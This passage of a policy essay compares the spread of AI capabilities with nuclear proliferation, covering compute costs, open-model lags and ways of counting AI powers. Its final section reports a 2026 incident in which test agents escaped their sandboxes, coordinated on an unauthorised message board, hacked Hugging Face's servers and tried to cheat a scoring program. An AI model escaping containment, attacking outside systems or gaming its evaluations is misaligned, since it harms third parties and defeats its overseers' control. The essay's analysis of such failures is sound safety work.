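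She applies this to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes non-proliferation measures to keep terrorists away from models they could misuse. She thinks pursuing that fixed-capability target indefinitely would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom. In her view, controls on chip exports can't stop someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement, though they may limit who builds the clusters for frontier training. She still supports measures that delay the spread of a dangerous ability so that others have time to prepare, a period she calls the adaptation buffer.

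Some people answer Toner that the frontier is also what matters for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. She accepts that this will work to some extent in some cases. But people still have to install software fixes, and a model that designs a vaccine can't manufacture or distribute the doses.

Her argument may be somewhat weaker for hacking than for biological weapons. The human body can't be regularly patched like software, so a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus stays dangerous until society has better vaccines, detection and protective equipment. Hackers will need a model nearer the frontier as defenders repair old software, so the speed of those repairs decides how long an old model stays useful to them.

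### How quickly an ability gets cheaper

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and that the price of computing stays the same. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, training a model with that ability would cost about $11 million after two years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, it would cost about $2.8 million.

Researchers disagree widely about the real value of *g*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard estimate as a threefold gain a year, based on a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covered models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two similar figures, about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues and a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei. But the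 2024 paper mainly covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text, and largely misses the later stages, which have produced much of the recent progress.

Estimates that try to include those stages are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The MIRI researcher found that, across models from 2023 to 2025, the least computing needed for each level of ability fell sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year, depending on how he combined the levels. For the following year he expected about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to two hundredfold.

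| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time to fall to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the ranges from Epoch AI and MIRI | $50 million | $25 million | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Illustration only | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Best guess from Epoch AI | $10 million | $1 million | 2 years |
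| 20× | Expectation from MIRI | $5 million | $250,000 | 1.5 years |
| 60× | Higher result from MIRI | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.1 years |

None of these numbers is very reliable. Few developers disclose how much computing they used, so researchers often draw a trend through a handful of points, and some trends give an absurd 30,000-fold a year. Published estimates for pre-training alone run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Newer models may also have trained on material resembling the tests, which would make progress look faster. Parker Whitfill objected that one of Ho's own papers wrongly treats all companies as having equally good methods, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. At 1.1-fold, the ability in the example would still cost $83 million after two years, and Toner's argument would be much weaker. Ho thinks such a low rate is unlikely, because several methods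 and some direct comparisons of models all point to a gain of several times a year.

He also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. Much of it may come from better training data, including data distilled from a stronger model, which must already exist. Some of the gain also depends on scale. In one set of experiments, an older design needed 6.3 times as much computing as the design behind today's language models in a small training run, and 26 times as much in a run thirty times larger. A group with few chips may therefore gain less from better methods than the averages suggest.

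The example covers only the final training run, but a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. Zhipu and MiniMax use much more computing for experiments than for their final runs. On the other hand, the example doesn't account for computing getting cheaper. Anyone who can download a model that already has the ability pays nothing to train it.

### How far open models trail the frontier

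In May 2026 Epoch AI measured how long that takes, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives each model a single capability number, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The slope reflects how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of *α*(*C* − *D*), so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

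Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average delay rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. On an average day the best open model was 8 points behind, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had found a delay of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models seem to have fallen slightly further behind.

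The true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The index also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. A short delay doesn't always mean a small difference in ability, either. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

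A government can't learn from a general index how close open models are to one dangerous ability. AISI's July 2026 study covered only hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. In ten runs of "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It had previously measured delays of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

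The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, the average cost at the developers' list prices was $12.50 with Opus and 28 cents with V4-Pro. Toner writes about the cost of reaching an ability, but these prices suggest that the cost of using it can fall just as steeply, at least for tasks the cheaper model can do reliably.

AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With a delay of four to seven months, an open model would have matched it between August and November. In AISI's joint test with CAISI, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at turning known Chrome flaws into working attacks, but far behind the leading American models. The headline in The Decoder suggested distillation might explain this.

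How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models depends on the test. Axios reported in August that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later Epoch AI, combining several hacking tests, placed it six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Even so, Epoch AI found that it could use public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Anyone with the weights can do this privately, so users depend on Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to deliver its fixes faster.

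### How slowly the bomb spread

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949 with the help of spies inside the American project, and Britain in 1952 after its scientists had worked on that project. France tested in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons, which most outsiders date to the late 1960s. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Nine states acquired the bomb in 61 years, not counting South Africa and the countries that briefly inherited Soviet weapons.

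The four years between the first two nuclear powers were far longer than the delays that Epoch AI and AISI measure between closed and open models. But the biggest difference is in how the technology spreads after that. Six decades after the first bomb, North Korea still needed its own reactor and reprocessing plant to make plutonium, as the first nuclear powers had. Once an AI model is openly released, anyone with suitable hardware can have it.

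Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Physics is only part of the reason there aren't more, since far more countries could have built a bomb and chose not to. A country has to decide to build a bomb, but much of AI's spread involves no such decision. A company that downloads an open model to help its programmers also gets whatever hacking ability the model has, whether or not the company wants it.

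## Can "AI powers" be counted as nuclear states are counted?

Waltz and Sagan could argue about whether a tenth nuclear state would be dangerous because they more or less agreed on which nine states already had nuclear weapons. People who discuss AI proliferation need a similar list. Most specialists give the same short list of nuclear states, although drawing it up takes some judgement. A list of AI powers can contain one country or nearly all of them, depending on what "having AI" means.

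### Five nuclear states or nine

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The definition is easy to apply because an explosion has a date. It also covers devices that a government calls peaceful, as India called the one it first tested, in 1974. That test came too late for India to qualify, so India can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty only if the members amend the text, and each of the five can veto an amendment.

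The definition determines each member's duties. The five promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. The other members promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Because the list closed in 1967, no government can gain the same legal status as the five by testing a bomb.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, publishes a yearly count of the states that actually have nuclear weapons. For the 2026 edition, Kristensen and Korda (2026) listed nine in *World nuclear forces*, adding India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel to the original five. They estimated that the nine had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that the United States and Russia held almost 86 per cent of them.

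The number of warheads is much less certain than the number of nuclear states. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had a stockpile of about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda put it closer to 4,400. The difference is larger than their estimate for India's whole arsenal, 190. Britain has stopped publishing its numbers, and the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their deployed forces expired in February 2026. None of this changes the count of nine nuclear states, because an error of 200 in Russia's stockpile doesn't add or remove a country.

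The historical total is less settled. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) count ten states that had acquired nuclear arsenals by 2012, presumably today's nine and South Africa, which dismantled its bombs. The article *Atomic Ambiguity* counts thirteen that are or once were armed. The extra three are probably Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which were left with Soviet warheads on their territory in 1991. Whether they count as former nuclear states depends on whether possession means having warheads on a state's territory or being able to fire them.

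### Israel, Iran and Japan

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its governments have repeated that they won't be the first to introduce them. No Israeli test has been confirmed, though according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, some suspect that Israel and South Africa held one together in 1979. SIPRI's latest estimate is that Israel has about 90 warheads, based largely on how much weapon-grade plutonium it has and how many of its missiles and aircraft could carry a warhead. SIPRI thinks the warheads are stored partly unassembled. If a state needed a confirmed test or an announcement to count as nuclear, Israel would be left out, but specialists include it because the indirect evidence is strong.

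Iran is not on the list, although inspectors know less about its uranium now than they did two years ago. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency still could not verify where the material was or what state it was in. The whereabouts of another 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium were also unknown. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and that Iran has long denied wanting a bomb. Leaving Iran off the list means judging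 that it has not made the material into a weapon, which inspectors currently cannot check.

Inspectors would find this difficult even with full access. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, which gives outsiders little to see. Monitors therefore focus on the production of bomb material, which is harder to hide. So when specialists say a country has no bomb, they often mean it has no unexplained uranium or plutonium.

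Japan, which has plutonium and the skills to use it but no weapon, is the usual example of nuclear latency. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. By this technical test, they find that 32 states have been latent at some point. Fuhrmann and Tkach count 31. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as countries that are latent today and do not intend to build weapons.

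People often exaggerate how close latent nuclear states are to a bomb. Sagan (2010) criticised Greenpeace for announcing that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. Defense Priorities' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025) gives two estimates for Japan, both collected by Reuters. A senior Japanese lawmaker said six months, while Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank, said Japan could make a device small enough for a missile within a couple of years. They may have been describing different weapons.

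In March 2026 the Chinese army's newspaper claimed that Japan's 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium would make about 5,500 warheads, as The EurAsian Times (2026) reported. That is 8 kilograms per warhead, the IAEA's significant quantity, so the newspaper seems to have divided the stockpile by that amount and treated the result as a warhead count. An older study from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that roughly three-quarters of Japan's plutonium was in Britain and France, and considered it highly unlikely that Japan would turn any of it into weapons. But the French military research institute IRSEM argues that Japan cultivates its ability to build a bomb and uses it as diplomatic leverage. If so, Japan is hard to place in a count that sorts states only into those with nuclear weapons and those without.

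So the nuclear count needs judgement too, but specialists can name the few doubtful cases, and they argue about the same evidence. Anyone who wants to include latent states can give a second number.

### What the first bomb is worth

Counting the countries that have a technology is useful only if having it makes a large difference. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, argue that this is true of nuclear weapons but not of AI. They call the strategic value of nuclear weapons binary, because a state either has them or doesn't, and even the oldest and crudest weapon has enormous consequences for international politics. The value of machine guns, aircraft carriers and electricity is continuous, meaning a country gains a little more from each improvement. They place AI in this second group because its value to a country depends on how well the systems perform.

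In Waltz's theory, the value of a nuclear arsenal jumps once some warheads might survive an attack, and further gains in size or quality add little. For AI, Horowitz and Kahn's view would imply that value rises gradually as capability grows.

The nuclear step isn't as clean as they suggest. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Matthew Fuhrmann revisits his argument that countries can sometimes get some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building nuclear weapons. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, calls latency "slippery" in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024) but accepts that countries on the brink of a weapon do seem to deter others somewhat. If so, deterrence begins before the first bomb. It may also keep growing afterwards. All nine nuclear states continued to strengthen their arsenals in 2025, which they would have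 little reason to do if a few old warheads were enough, though Waltz thought much of such spending was a waste. Either way, the largest change still comes somewhere around the first usable weapons, so a list of possessors is informative.

Horowitz and Kahn are right that nothing similar happens when a country gets its first AI model. Every country whose citizens use a chatbot has AI in some sense, and nobody treats it differently for it. A model also loses value once others have one as good and have repaired the flaws it can find, whereas the Hiroshima bomb was no less destructive after the Soviet Union tested its own.

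Individual abilities can still arrive in jumps, even if a general score rises smoothly. In AISI's simulated network attack, a model that completes 22 of the 32 steps has not taken over the network, because that requires completing all 32. A government could reasonably draw a line there. But the line separates models, and each model may have millions of users in dozens of countries, so it doesn't sort countries into two groups.

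### A threshold nobody may notice

The strongest reply to Horowitz and Kahn concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. A system good enough at AI research might help design a better successor, which would design a better one still. If each round made the next one faster, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it. The leading country might then use its advantage to disable its enemies' defences or outgrow them economically. Horowitz and Kahn concede that such a breakthrough could make the value of AI binary by giving its creator a lasting advantage. They add that superintelligence is unproven and ambiguous, and that AI has strategic value long before anyone reaches it.

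Every link in that chain is open to doubt. Improvement might slow for lack of chips or time to run experiments. Turning a research lead into a military one takes more than a model, since software has military effects only when someone connects it to weapons or infrastructure, as Dumbacher (2025) points out in *The Path of Most Resistance*. A threshold of this kind would also not fit the proliferation frame especially well. Waltz and Sagan asked what happens as more states cross a line, but if the first to cross gains an advantage that nobody can overcome, there will only be one possessor.

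Even if there is such a line, governments can't count AI powers without knowing who has crossed it. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, compares this problem with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In the weeks after the test, paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. According to the essay, governments are unlikely to have anything like those filters to detect the first superintelligence. They may misjudge how far a rival has got, as many did before Sputnik in 1957 and before DeepSeek's cheap models, and people may take years to agree that a system counts as superintelligence.

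Specialists disagree about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage expects at least a version confined to computers by the end of 2027. Kreps means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Brundage means computers doing almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he expects some kinds of work to reach that point well before others. On his definition, the threshold is crossed in thousands of small steps over several years, with no single detectable event comparable to a nuclear test.

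Kreps thinks that the murky period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She contrasts AI with nuclear systems, which are "hardware-bound, visible, and countable", while most progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. She proposes that governments watch indirect signs such as published test results, the size of computing sites and their energy use. From these, governments could tell which companies were spending the most and roughly how good their released models were, but not what a company had built and kept to itself. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that what leaders believe about a rival's AI can matter as much as the truth, so a bad count could do harm even if the AGI threshold did not exist.

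### Five ways to count AI powers

Leaving superintelligence aside, a country can "have AI" today in at least five senses, and each gives a different total.

In the strictest sense, an AI power is a country that is home to a model near the frontier, but how near is a choice. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, China's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scores about 158. If a country needs a model within five points of GPT-5.5, only the United States qualifies by these scores. If it needs one within ten, China does too. The count also depends on the cut-off in yaroslavvb's comparison on a different index, where the best closed model scores 60 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scores 51. A cut-off of 55 gives one country and a cut-off of 50 gives two. A lower cut-off would eventually include France, home of Mistral, and then others.

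Nothing happens at 50 or 55 that would justify putting the line there. The result may depend on noise, since a cut-off of 151 on Epoch AI's index would admit Kimi K2.6 and exclude GPT-5, which is not measurably worse. An index can also miss a country altogether, because its makers score only the models they have been able to test. It omits any model that an army keeps secret, and may omit one that a small developer built mainly for Korean or Arabic.

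By a looser definition, an AI power is any country that is home to a notable model. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, listed notable models from seven countries in 2024. American institutions produced 40, Chinese ones 15 and French ones three, while Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had one each. Deciding which models are notable takes judgment, since they can qualify by advancing the field, attracting many citations or having many users. The survey counts each year's releases, so a country drops out in any year it releases no notable model.

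Other lists count the countries that host large AI computing clusters. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford found such clusters in only about 32 countries. In earlier work they used "Compute North" for countries whose data centres have chips suited to training advanced models, and "Compute South" for those whose chips are better suited to running finished ones. They called the rest, most of the world, the "Compute Desert". Such a list is probably the closest AI equivalent to a list of latent nuclear states, since it shows which countries have the equipment to do more.

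But the owner of a cluster is often foreign. American and Chinese companies run most of the world's AI data centres, including many outside their own borders. Nuclear weapons are sometimes based abroad too. The United States has long kept bombs at bases in Europe, and Belarus's president said in December 2025 that Russia had stationed Oreshnik missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, in his country. SIPRI doesn't count a country as nuclear-armed for hosting another's weapons, because the owner keeps control of them. Control of a data centre is harder to assign. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese customer, the Malaysian government can switch off the electricity or seize the building, the American owner can close the customer's account, and the Chinese customer decides what the chips compute and takes the finished model home.

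In the fourth sense, a country has AI if someone there can run a good open-weight model. Nearly every country qualifies, since a company can do this with suitable chips, or with a credit card and an internet connection. Countries differ mainly in how many users they can serve. A list of them would be pointless, but a government worried about criminals should care more about this sense than about the first three.

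The last sense of "AI power" is a country where AI is widely used, which matters most if Ding is right that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology than from inventing it. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, and 61 per cent in Singapore. The United States came 24th, with 28 per cent. Microsoft sells AI products and works partly from its own data, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but even a large error wouldn't bring the United States to the top. The Emirates wouldn't lead any list based on models. Counting only countries where more than half of working-age people use AI gives two AI powers, not including the United States, and lowering the threshold to 28 per cent gives 24.

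| What a country must have | How many qualify | What changes the total |
|---|---|---|
| A model near the frontier | 1 or 2 | How many points behind the leader still counts |
| Any notable model | 7 in 2024 | Who decides what is notable, and which year |
| Large AI computing clusters | About 32 in 2025 | Whether hosting foreign-owned chips counts |
| The ability to run open-weight models | Nearly all | How many users the country has to serve |
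| Wide use of AI | 2 or 24 in late 2025 | What share of people has to use it |

The nuclear totals also differ, from five under the treaty to nine today and about thirty if latent states, those with the means to make a bomb, are included. But each of those lists contains all the states on the shorter ones, and the AI lists don't follow that pattern. The United States is first on the strictest and 24th on the last, while the Emirates lead the last without a model near the frontier. A speaker who says there are two AI powers, or thirty, may be right on one definition and badly wrong on the one the audience has in mind.

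### Companies as possessors

Counting AI powers by country assumes that countries possess the AI. Governments own nuclear warheads and have their soldiers guard them, and the NPT reflects this by allowing only states to join. Most frontier models belong to companies, whose plans and incentives may differ from those of their governments, as Kreps notes. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the state isolated the Manhattan Project's scientists, whereas recent progress in AI owes a good deal to companies that published their models.

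The United States has Mythos in a weaker sense than it has Trident missiles, which a president can use without negotiating terms of service with their maker. In its disputes with Anthropic, the American government was able to stop the company from selling its best models, but not to make it drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

It's harder still to say what the Chinese state has. The House committee's report examines Zhipu, but outsiders can't easily tell how far the Chinese army can draw on other developers. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, which makes the models available to both the Chinese and American armies.

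Some companies are hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so one could credit its models to Britain, the United States or both. Counting companies instead of countries avoids the problem and produces a longer list. The United States has at least OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China has at least DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Each of these eight has its own security and its own commercial reasons to release a model, so together they pose a different problem from two governments. Counting companies is more useful to someone worried about accidents or theft. For a war over Taiwan, it probably still makes sense to count governments and ask what each can demand from its own firms.

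### A line that keeps moving

The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is fixed. It covers states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and a state that qualified with a crude device still has that legal status. Nuclear weapons also remain important, so the list of nine nuclear-armed states changes only when a state builds its first bomb or gives up its last.

AI has no natural threshold that could permanently separate AI powers from other countries. If a government in August 2025 had defined an AI power as a country with a model as good as GPT-5, then the best in the world, only the United States would have qualified at first. Eight months later, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scores about the same, and most countries would have qualified. The government could keep the list short by raising the bar each time the leaders improve, but then countries would drop out without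 losing any capability, whereas no nuclear state has ever lost its status because another state built a better bomb. For example, a rule might count only models that trail the best by no more than three months. Epoch AI's average delay for open models rose from three months to four, so under that rule their developers would have lost their place even though their models were improving a great deal.

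Whether the line is fixed or moves depends on the purpose of the count. Toner's two kinds of target apply here too. A list of countries at the frontier will probably stay short, while a list of countries with a fixed capability will only grow. "AI proliferation" can describe either, so it can be true at the same time that two countries have frontier AI and that the whole world does, depending on which line is used.

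### What a better measure would report

Nuclear specialists already track more than the count of nine nuclear states. SIPRI reports how many warheads each state has, how many are on missiles or at bomber bases, and how uncertain the estimates are. Researchers who study latency look at what nuclear facilities a state has, and negotiators with Iran spent years arguing over how many months the country would need to make enough material for a bomb. An AI measure could likewise report several quantities, with dates and margins of error.

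A useful report would show how many months each country's best model trails the world's best, broken down by type of ability, since a model can be close on mathematics and far behind on hacking. It would show how much computing power the country hosts, who owns it and who rents it. It would state whether the government can use the leading models without the developer's consent or can only forbid their sale. It would also measure AI use, preferably distinguishing firms that have rebuilt their work around AI from those that tried a chatbot once.

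The United States would then appear as the leader in models and computing power, with middling use of AI and a government that has quarrelled with one of its main suppliers. The Emirates would appear with very wide use and no frontier model, and Malaysia with many chips that mostly serve foreign companies. These descriptions are longer than "AI power", but a reader could tell from them which country a chip embargo would hurt, or which could lose its access to AI if a foreign company withdrew.

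Dangerous abilities need a separate report, with little in it about countries. For hacking, it would list the models that can finish a standard attack, note which of them anyone can download, and give the cost of one attempt. For models that can't be downloaded, it would estimate how easily a customer can get past the safeguards. Tests by AISI and Epoch AI already supply parts of this. The most useful figures would be how many people could obtain the ability this month, and at what price. The number of people will be a rough estimate, because nobody can count the copies of downloaded models that users pass on. Dumbacher notes that arms control has historically depended on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders can see, and she doubts that they will be able to see any of these for AGI. Researchers would have to measure AI abilities by buying or downloading the models and trying the attacks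 themselves, which would leave out models that a company or an army had never released.

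## Which of Waltz's and Sagan's arguments still hold for AI?

Waltz and Sagan mostly argued about how the owners of nuclear weapons would behave. A government can ask how the owners of advanced AI models are likely to behave, even without an agreed list of AI powers. Waltz was hopeful because he thought a small force is enough to deter an attack, slow spread gives owners time to learn, and everyone can imagine how terrible a mistake would be. Sagan feared that organisations would mishandle the weapons and that terrorists might get hold of them.

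### Is a small force enough?

Waltz argued that a state needs only enough warheads to hurt an attacker badly, so it has no reason to match a rival's arsenal. He expected new nuclear states to settle for "a modest sufficiency". He cited the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who said France set its forces at the level its own deterrent required, regardless of how other countries' forces developed. France could do this because a rival's better missiles didn't make French missiles useless.

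Models used for hacking compete with each other, at least indirectly, because newer ones help defenders repair the flaws that older ones exploit. A government that kept using the best model of 2025 would be able to hack less with it every year. In that respect, the model would be more like the battleships that the *Dreadnought* made obsolete than like a French missile.

Waltz also wrote that states that want only to deter should race "only if a first-strike capability is within reach", meaning the ability to disarm the other side in one blow. He thought nuclear states could not achieve this. But people who expect AI to speed up its own development think an ever-growing lead could give one country something similar. Anyone who believes that has a reason to race by Waltz's logic.

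Nobody has shown that such a runaway lead is possible, and open models have fallen only slightly further behind the frontier. If Ding is right that countries gain most from using a technology widely, a follower also has an economic reason to stay calm, because last year's model may be good enough for that. But this isn't Waltz's argument, and it won't reassure a defence ministry that fears a rival's next model.

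Waltz's conclusion that the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely also depends on secure retaliation, meaning that an attacker can never be sure of destroying every warhead that could be used to retaliate. AI has no agreed counterpart, so his conclusion would not follow for AI even if every owner of a frontier model behaved carefully.

### Does the spread leave time to learn?

Waltz thought that states need time to learn to live with nuclear weapons, so he did not recommend rapid spread, the only kind he called "true proliferation."

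Waltz had reason to expect nuclear weapons to keep spreading slowly. A poor country needs many years and a stable team of engineers and administrators to build a bomb. Governments in turmoil rarely plan that far ahead, and soldiers who want power at home would rather have troops than warheads. The countries that succeed have trained scientists who can look after the weapons. The difficulty of building a bomb therefore gives the world time and keeps the weapons away from many of the people least able to control them.

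Open-weight models have no such filter, so a militia in a collapsing state can download one as soon as a bank can. Being able to run a model is also weak evidence that someone can control what it does, whereas building a warhead at least shows some technical discipline.

Open models reach abilities similar to those of closed models within months, and institutions usually take longer than that to learn. After its own models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". If open models follow with the lag of four to seven months that Epoch AI and AISI have measured, they would get there between about November 2026 and February 2027.

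Learning may be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons in one respect, because a company can survive an AI accident, study it and publish what went wrong within weeks, while a country can't practise with small nuclear wars. That helps only if other developers act on the lessons before their own models are as capable. Waltz's argument holds up better for training frontier models, because the cost of chips limits how many developers can do it.

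### AI has had no Hiroshima

Waltz thought nuclear weapons make leaders careful because anyone can picture what happens if a war gets out of hand. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed everyone what these weapons can do.

Nothing comparable has happened with AI. According to the essay carried by Minval, recent reports of models escaping from test environments alarmed Washington, but these events are far from most people's lives, have done no large-scale damage and seem unlikely to create enough lasting political pressure for serious oversight. The harm from AI may also never be concentrated in a single day. The article summarised by CISAC compares AI harms such as disinformation and political polarisation to nuclear winter, the slow disruption of the climate that could follow a nuclear war. People find it hard to fear harm that builds up gradually and has many causes.

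OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July break-in a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning shot and said it might be the last. The break-in frightened the company, which delayed some of its most advanced training. But the public has little to picture except stolen passwords on a company's servers.

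States learned slowly and incompletely from Hiroshima. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan soon afterwards and kept working on its own bomb. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officers planned an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. A disaster caused by AI might produce equally slow and partial rules, so waiting for one before making rules would be a bad plan. Waltz could answer that both leaders backed down in 1962.

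The July break-in also differs from Hiroshima, which made governments careful with enemies by showing them what an enemy could do to them on purpose. The break-in showed a company what its own models could do by accident, the kind of danger Sagan wrote about, and may make the company more careful with its tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Sagan argued that organisations handling dangerous technology will have serious accidents even when their leaders want to be safe. The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are the best test of this argument for AI.

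OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Many copies of the models worked as agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

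About 1,200 agents, each supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board over the week of 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Gibbons puts the traffic at over 70,000 messages and files. METR counted about 700 agents that joined an attack on Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of its servers and copying a limited amount of private data. No person had told the agents to do any of this. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

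OpenAI blames its training and the test. During training, agents had increasingly earned rewards for elaborate cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat again. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. They were trying to get past a check that wasn't in OpenAI's version of the program, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

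People at OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

- **Mid-May:** Agents in training began leaving notes for one another.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, then repaired it.
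- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected the wider problem, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, but colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signals.

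Sagan found much the same in the American air force. During the Cuban missile crisis, senior officers either never heard about the most serious safety problems or did not recognise them. The air force did not change the relevant procedures, and similar problems recurred in the nuclear alert of October 1973.

Sagan's point that safety measures can cause accidents also applies to AI. Agents got onto the internet through an internal service that OpenAI used partly to reduce their direct contact with it. The hacking test was also a safety measure, since OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Similarly, the bomber that circled over the radar station at Thule to prevent a false alarm could have caused one.

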